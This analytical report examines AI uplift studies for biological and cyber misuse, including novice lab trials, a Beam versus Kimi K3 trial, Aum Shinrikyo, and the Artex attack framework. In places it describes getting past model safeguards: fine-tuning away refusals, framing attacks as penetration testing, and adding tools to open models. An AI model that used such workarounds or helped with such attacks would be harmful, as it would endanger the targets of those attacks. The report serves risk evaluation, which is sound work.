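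Participants may also have used the models poorly. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. The models could have examined photographs of their experiments. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), lists slow learning by users as one reason such trials might underestimate what AI can do in the real world. But participants who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more practice with the same chat window might have made little difference.

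The models also often got DNA sequences and materials wrong in the assembly task, although they gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not. This is evidence against Brent and McKelvey's view that words are enough, although the high success rate for growing cells without AI supports their claim that novices can learn more than experts expect.

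The result lowered some people's estimates of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the result and one another's predictions. They also thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Apparently, they expected obstacles other than laboratory skill to stop many would-be attackers.

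### Novices at a computer

Researchers from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI found much larger effects when the work required no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), they gave novices difficult questions and design problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

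The models were mostly from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for some participants, Claude Opus 4. After adjusting for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimated that AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Its 95 percent interval ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

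| Test | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, laboratory problems with viruses | 5% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, laboratory problems with dangerous pathogens | 10% | 41% |
| Designing DNA fragments by computer | 17% | 78% |
| Long-form virology design task | 58% | 53% |

The last task was the exception. The models had less to add because the researchers had given participants the main scientific paper they needed. This suggests that AI may help most when people do not know where to look. However, the result is hard to interpret because the researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused.

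On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this comparison probably overstates the novices' advantage.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, for example, novices with AI scored 25 percent, while models answering alone scored 49 percent. Some novices presumably rejected correct answers or gave the models worse questions than those on the test. A study of novices can therefore underestimate what a model could provide, even when its answers are unrestricted.

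Refusals were apparently a small obstacle. About 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, though some may have met refusals without mentioning them. Many of the questions also did not sound harmful.

Anthropic found a similar effect on planning. It gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. RAND, OpenAI and Meta had earlier used a similar design without finding a clear benefit. The results may differ mainly because the models had improved, though Anthropic's study also differed in its participants, scoring and time limit.

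### Why the two kinds of test disagree

A model can do most of a computer-based task, so a novice who copies its answer gets full marks even without understanding it. In a laboratory, the model can at most suggest what to do next, and the novice still has to do it correctly, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem. For a test question, an expert has already done much of that work by picking out the relevant facts and stating them in technical language. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason benchmarks may overstate how useful a model is to a beginner.

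Differences in how researchers measured success also contributed to the different results. Zhang and colleagues could combine many answers from each person, while the main laboratory result depended on whether people completed three difficult tasks in eight weeks. A model that helped people through the early steps would improve their score in a study like Zhang's, but not necessarily in the laboratory study.

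The results on DNA design suggest that tools may also matter. Novices with AI did very well at designing DNA fragments on a computer, but in the laboratory trial the models often gave people the wrong sequences. The novices in the computer task could program, and software can check whether a set of fragments fits together. If that explains the difference, better software around the models might prevent some of the mistakes that held people back in the laboratory.

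The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. A model that greatly improves a written plan may still add little to a beginner's chance of carrying it out. This implies that any finding of "little uplift" from the early tests should specify what people were trying to do.

### Beam and Kimi K3

By late 2026, developers were releasing open-weight models much stronger than Llama 3.1, but their tests with human participants were not always better. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial the company ran before releasing the weights of its first model, Beam. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten could use only an early version of Beam, and the other ten could use only Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.

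An expert graded each plan against 14 requirements. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial cannot establish this, because it had no comparison group using only the internet. It also cannot show whether the person who scored 56 was lucky, already knew something useful or was unusually good at using the model. The many zeros suggest that most novices could not turn either model's answers into an adequate plan in five hours.

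Beam's lower score may also reflect its refusals. On a SecureBio test of high-risk biological requests, Beam refused 65 percent and Kimi K3 refused no more than 36 percent. Reflection AI does not say how often either model refused people in the trial. A lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain Beam's score. Beam got 61 percent on a version of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest score among 13 open-weight models, and Kimi K3 got 60 percent. According to SecureBio, a model needs 31 percent to beat the typical expert.

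If refusals caused the difference, removing them would eliminate it. But Reflection AI reports no test of a version of Beam with its refusals removed or with further training in biology. The altered versions it tested were compressed copies, which use less memory, and they refused harmful requests about as often as the original. It also tested Beam with web search, hostile instructions and automated attempts to get past its safeguards.

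Reflection AI neither removed Beam's refusals nor trained it further for its tests. That is hard to excuse in late 2026, more than a year after OpenAI tried both on gpt-oss, particularly as Reflection AI recommends Beam as a base for fine-tuning. The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material increase over comparable open-weight models. That may be right, since the other models scored about as well on many of the tests, but the company compared the models without training any of them for the task.

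### From stronger models to weaker ones

The laboratory trial bears on the early null results through a simple argument. If the best models of mid-2025 gave novices little help, then weaker open-weight models from 2024 should have given them no more. Let U be the number by which a model multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical laboratory task. The argument, with the top of Hong and colleagues' interval as the limit, is

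U(2024 open model) ≤ U(mid-2025 models) ≤ about 2.6

The inequality on the left is plausible, because the people in the trial would probably have done no better with Llama 3.1. They could switch between several leading models. METR reports that o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. Anthropic reports that Claude's score on the same test rose from below the expert level to well above it within a year.

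Removing Llama's refusals would do little to change this. The trial's tasks were harmless, so participants could already ask almost anything they needed to. An attacker could question an altered Llama about a dangerous virus with similar freedom, but its answers would be less informed.

The trial supports the claim that 2024 models gave no large uplift, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Its upper limit of 2.6 is far from zero uplift, and even the best estimate of 1.4 would matter if many people were trying. The trial also covers only laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues' results are less reassuring about planning and design, where stronger models helped a lot and nobody has measured how much less the older ones would have helped.

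Several differences between the trial and a real attack could also weaken the argument. The participants used the models poorly, but this matters only if an attacker would use them better. The same untrained person would probably get even less help from Llama 3.1 than from o3, but an expert user of Llama 3.1 might get more than a beginner with o3. An attacker might also work for a year instead of eight weeks, and nobody knows whether the internet-only group would have caught up by then or the AI group would have pulled ahead.

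Fine-tuning is the difference most specific to open-weight models. Nobody trained the models in the trial for its tasks, but an attacker could train Llama 3.1 for a single purpose. The argument would fail on this point only if that training made Llama more useful in the laboratory than the best general models of 2025. This seems unlikely because training gpt-oss in biology produced only small gains, but OpenAI did not test whether it made the model more useful to people in a laboratory.

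The argument is weakest for skilled attackers. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer, ask a precise follow-up question and carry out the advice, so the obstacles that held novices back may not apply. But a trained biologist also needs less help, so the overall effect is hard to predict. Brent and McKelvey criticised existing benchmarks for overlooking people who already have skills, and the laboratory trial does not resolve that criticism. METR's author thinks researchers should start developing trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be much harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

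A laboratory trial with an altered 2024 open-weight model would test the argument directly. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, mostly for fixed expenses, and METR's author says adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants. The group using that model would still need enough people to detect a modest effect.

For future releases, METR's author proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between, because a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a danger. The author acknowledges that this does not work for releases that nobody can reverse. An open-weight model would therefore need a large trial before its release.

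## Did testers try as hard as a realistic attacker would?

Testers gave the people in their studies more help than most known attackers could have arranged, but they often did less to the models than an attacker could have done for a few hundred dollars. This second shortfall matters more for hacking than for biology. In 2026, attackers were connecting cheap open models to ready-made hacking software. In biology, the best-documented attackers spent years and millions of dollars and still failed in the laboratory.

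### The case for the testers

A test that assumes a brilliant attacker with unlimited money poorly predicts what ordinary criminals will do with a model. In some respects, the early testers already assumed an attacker with unusually good support. RAND's three-person teams combined different kinds of expertise and could spend up to 240 hours on a plan, Meta supplied a library of relevant papers, and OpenAI gave trained biologists a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests.

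A lone attacker would have to find the papers, set up the software and recruit the biologist, all without attracting attention. Few known attackers have shown any skill in machine learning, and someone who has never trained a model is unlikely to choose good examples or notice when training has damaged the model. OpenAI, by contrast, assumed an attacker with a million dollars and excellent training software.

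### Aum Shinrikyo

The history of Aum Shinrikyo gives this defence some support. Aum was a Japanese cult that killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with the nerve agent sarin. It had earlier tried to make biological weapons, and *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) calls this the most extensive such programme by any non-state group. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. A team led by the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig used these interviews for a long study, and *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is its fullest version.

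The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult made its first attempts in 1990, dismantled its facilities that autumn because it expected a police raid, and started again in 1992. It released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo, but this apparently harmed nobody, including members who accidentally exposed themselves.

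Bleek argues that the cult would probably have failed even without the obstacle that stopped it, because several others remained. In particular, its members lacked tacit knowledge of how to work with bacteria. They also had to work in secret, and seem to have avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace them. No participant in the early studies had to work in secret. The cult came nowhere near success despite having so much money and time, so a somewhat better plan from a chatbot might not have been enough for a less capable group.

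But Bleek blames Aum's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that other groups may be more competent. Aum began mass production without establishing that its product was dangerous. A model that pointed out basic mistakes might have helped such a group more than it would help a careful team. The early studies could not have detected this, because they scored written plans and did not follow people over months as they carried out their plans and corrected mistakes.

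Aum also shows that attackers without a government behind them can have a seven-figure budget like OpenAI's. It is less certain that such a group would spend the money on training a model. Aum's members were also interested in plasma guns and earthquake machines, and Bleek describes them as quick to lose interest and careless about technical problems. Aum is also only one case, and a very unusual one.

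### What attackers did with open models in 2026

Hackers' use of AI is better documented because hackers leave traces on the computers they attack. On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about Artex, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools. The user describes a goal, and AI agents turn it into commands and carry out most of the intrusion. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. Some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet.

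Artex works with any language model, including Claude and GPT. On the attackers' own installations, the FBI found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were cheap and capable enough, and they showed no obvious safeguards when users presented an attack as penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses). That suggests most of these attackers had not altered the models, since removing the refusals would have made a cover story unnecessary.

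Some better-resourced groups used the same kind of tools. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a China-linked group that combined Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle, reports that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to write malware. AI may not have caused the whole increase.

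The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* links the lower cost of attacks to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency named Artex as the main framework and listed five others. Attacks had become faster, more thorough and cheaper, but the agency said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the agents' tools gave them no new capability.

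These warnings are good evidence of how much effort attackers make. The typical attacker in them used an existing model and an existing tool, and sometimes made up an innocent reason for the request. Neither Greig nor Martin mentions any attacker who trained a model. Testers can therefore defend skipping expensive training on the grounds that most attackers skip it too, but they can't defend skipping tools that way, because these attackers typically used them.

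But investigators do not see every attacker. The NCSC described the activity as noisy and easy to detect, and a person who leaves a control panel open to the internet is probably not among the most careful. A skilled group that had trained its own model would be much harder to find.

The NCSC's finding also can't show what anyone could have done with a model from 2024. Artex came out in August 2026, and attackers mostly ran it with models much stronger than Llama 3.1. Many earlier open models could not use such tools at all. In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that they knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Sellers on the dark web were advertising tools that supposedly automated this search, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models.

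The delay of more than two years may have occurred because the models of 2024 were too weak, or because attackers were waiting for someone to build a convenient tool. The attackers could have connected Artex to Llama 3.1, whose weights are still in circulation, but they chose newer models. This slightly supports the argument that attackers replace old models instead of improving them.

### The steps in order of effort

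The table lists what an attacker could have done to an open model in 2024, starting with the steps that take the least money and skill.

| Step | Who could do it in 2024 | Did the early tests include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Download a model whose refusals someone else has removed | Anyone able to run a downloaded model or rent a computer that could | Sometimes. Gopal and colleagues used one, without an internet-only group. OpenAI's biology study and Meta's phishing test used the developer's own non-refusing version. |
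| Add ordinary tools, such as web search, a command line and a loop for retrying | A competent programmer, or anyone who found a finished version online | Unevenly. Meta's chemical and biological study had good tools, its autonomous hacking test a basic loop, and its test on small programs none. |
| Spend tens of dollars on computing, for more attempts or light training | Someone comfortable with programming and public training software | Rarely. Gopal and colleagues spent $20 on extra training. Meta ran its autonomous attacker a few dozen times. |
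| Run a training project costing a million dollars or more | AI companies, states and perhaps a rich group able to hire specialists | No |

Altering an open-weight model was already realistic in 2023, when outside developers altered Llama 2. Kapoor and colleagues report that people had also adapted open image models to make sexual images of specific individuals without their consent. Once someone had published an adapted model, people without expertise could use it far more easily because they did not need to train anything themselves.

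None of the early studies clearly compared people using an altered open model with people using only the internet, and cost can't explain why. Altering Llama 2 had cost about $200, while RAND's 45 participants could spend up to 3,600 hours in total on their plans, worth more than $100,000 at $30 an hour. RAND didn't name its models, and they may have been closed, which could have prevented it from altering them. Meta, however, had the weights of its own models, as well as versions that did not refuse.

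Omitting this step probably mattered less than its low price suggests. Refusals hid little of the models' knowledge on harmless questions, and hackers in 2026 often got what they wanted from released models by using a cover story. RAND's written advice on getting past refusals imitated that approach fairly well. Omitting tools was more serious. By mid-2024, researchers had published agents that a programmer could copy, and Google had shown how badly Meta's single-prompt tests underestimated two closed models.

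An attacker with tens of dollars could do less with a model in 2024 than a year later. Attackers could already pay for repeated attempts, which accounted for most of the improvement when researchers later spent under $36 on a 2024 model. But the cheap way to teach a model to reason at length appeared only in January 2025, so testers in July 2024 can't be faulted for not trying it.

The seven-figure project is the easiest of the early testers' omissions to defend. Few attackers could have run one, and most who had the money would have had other uses for it, such as laboratory equipment or experienced hackers. This defence is much weaker if the attacker is a state.

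### More time, more people and shared improvements

Critics reply that attackers have years to work, far longer than the hours given to test participants. One person working full time for a year puts in about 2,000 hours, more than eight times what a RAND team could spend in total. Aum is evidence that some attackers do persist for years, but also that persistence may not be enough.

But an attacker who works for years can switch models. Someone who started with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 could have switched to DeepSeek's much stronger R1 six months later. A long project is therefore a reason to worry about the models released during it, and only partly a reason to doubt the test of the first one.

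A small study can also miss rare successes, which matter when there are many attackers. If a thousand people each independently have a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

The weight of this objection depends on how many people try. Many people try hacking, as the 1,600 exposed Artex panels suggest, even if some people ran several. Very few have tried biological attacks so far. Bleek counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread an airborne biological weapon: Aum's, and the 2001 anthrax letters to American politicians and journalists. A model might also lead more people to try, by making an attack seem within their reach. Uplift studies can't measure this effect, because the researchers tell every participant to try.

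The claim that attackers know little about machine learning is least convincing when people share their work, because only one of them needs the skill. METR's hypothetical biology start-up would unintentionally provide that skill, much as DeepSeek did when it published its improved versions of Llama and Qwen.

Artex shows how quickly outsiders can misuse a useful release. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, published it as a tool for penetration testing. In October 2026 the developer said that malicious users were abusing it, denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually withdrew it. Greig reports that the FBI warned Artex was still spreading through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition. Model weights would likewise keep spreading after their developer withdrew them.

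Before release, testers can make the cheap improvements to a model themselves and leave a safety margin for the rest, including those nobody has made yet. The early testers who relied on attackers' lack of skill took neither precaution.

### Does slow feedback protect biology?

Extra time helps an attacker only if they can tell what worked. Let T be the time available and τ the time that one attempt takes, including checking the result. The number of attempts is then

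k = T / τ

Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. If a laboratory attempt takes two weeks, an attacker can make 26 in a year, with about a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A hacker who can make a thousand attempts on a copy of some software is almost certain to succeed. Both estimates assume that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has succeeded, which is harder in the laboratory.

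Rapid trial and error is visible in the recent attacks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists quick changes to failed requests among the signs that an AI agent is at work. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's required term for AI, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains.)

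A live target can still notice failed attempts and shut the attacker out. But Greig reports that Artex works so fast that defenders struggle to keep up, even though it sets off their alarms. Attackers who don't mind which organisation they breach can also move on to the next, so being noticed limits them less than it would a spy who needs to get into one particular network.

Aum had far worse feedback. Investigators still don't know for certain which step failed, so the cult could hardly have known what to correct. Its members also went ahead even though tests on mice had shown no effect. They were slow to give up on biology after failing, but their leader eventually decided that the United States had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

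So biology probably does allow less trial and error than hacking. The difference is smaller for biology work done on a computer, such as designing DNA fragments, where software can check some results immediately.

A reassuring result in biology is weak evidence about chemistry. When Danzig presented his findings in 2011, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a person with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum's record fits this, since its sarin killed people and its biological weapons did not. Of the early studies with an internet-only group, only Meta's covered chemical weapons.

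### Which attacker does marginal risk require?

How hard a tester should try depends on the question. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to assess marginal risk, and adapted a method from computer security to do so. An analysis of any particular misuse should go through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
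3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse in this way and judged six incomplete. One of the six was the Llama 2 experiment by Gopal and colleagues, which they marked as having no evidence of added risk. They stressed that an incomplete analysis may still be sound, but cannot by itself show that open models make society less safe.

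Under the framework, testers should name an attacker and then allow whatever that attacker could do in the test. Neither worst-case nor typical-case testing is required as such. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to use realistic attackers, or to explain why a speculative one produces evidence that applies more generally.

A worst-case test can satisfy that second condition if the result is reassuring. If a seven-figure project fails to make a model dangerous, a hobbyist with the same model will almost certainly fail too, but if the project succeeds, the hobbyist's chances are still unknown. A reassuring result from a typical-case test, by contrast, does not cover more capable attackers. Meta tested what modest attackers could do, found little, and then judged the risk of releasing the weights to everyone.

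The choice also depends on how many attackers of each kind there are. For attackers of type i, let nᵢ be the number who try, pᵢ their chance of success with the model, qᵢ their chance without it, and hᵢ the harm that one success does. A simple version of marginal risk is then

M = Σ nᵢ × (pᵢ − qᵢ) × hᵢ

Suppose a model raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points for a thousand unskilled attackers, and by 5 points for two well-funded groups. Each kind then accounts for 0.1 extra successful attacks, and a tester who studied only typical attackers would miss half of the added risk. (The formula treats n as fixed, so it also misses anyone whom the model encourages to try.)

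There are many unskilled hackers, so tests that simulate a typical attacker are very informative about hacking, as long as the simulated attacker has tools. Attempts at biological attacks are rare, but one success could be catastrophic, so a few capable groups may account for most of the risk. Biology tests therefore need to come closer to simulating the worst case, even though most criminals have little skill.

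The comparison without the model, q, needs as much care as p. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and events in 2026 support this warning. The NCSC mentioned illegal resellers alongside open models, and Amazon found groups that stole credentials for AI services and used the stolen access to look for more. If attackers can get closed models this way, publishing weights adds less risk than it would if companies could keep criminals out.

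Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By late 2026 the NCSC's David Chismon was warning that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. His warning doesn't refute their judgement, which was about weaker models and a narrower activity.

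The recent rise in AI-assisted attacks does not measure marginal risk either. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. People might have carried out some of the attacks that the NCSC described three weeks later even without AI. The agency also believed that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks, so the added risk falls mainly on organisations that had neglected it.
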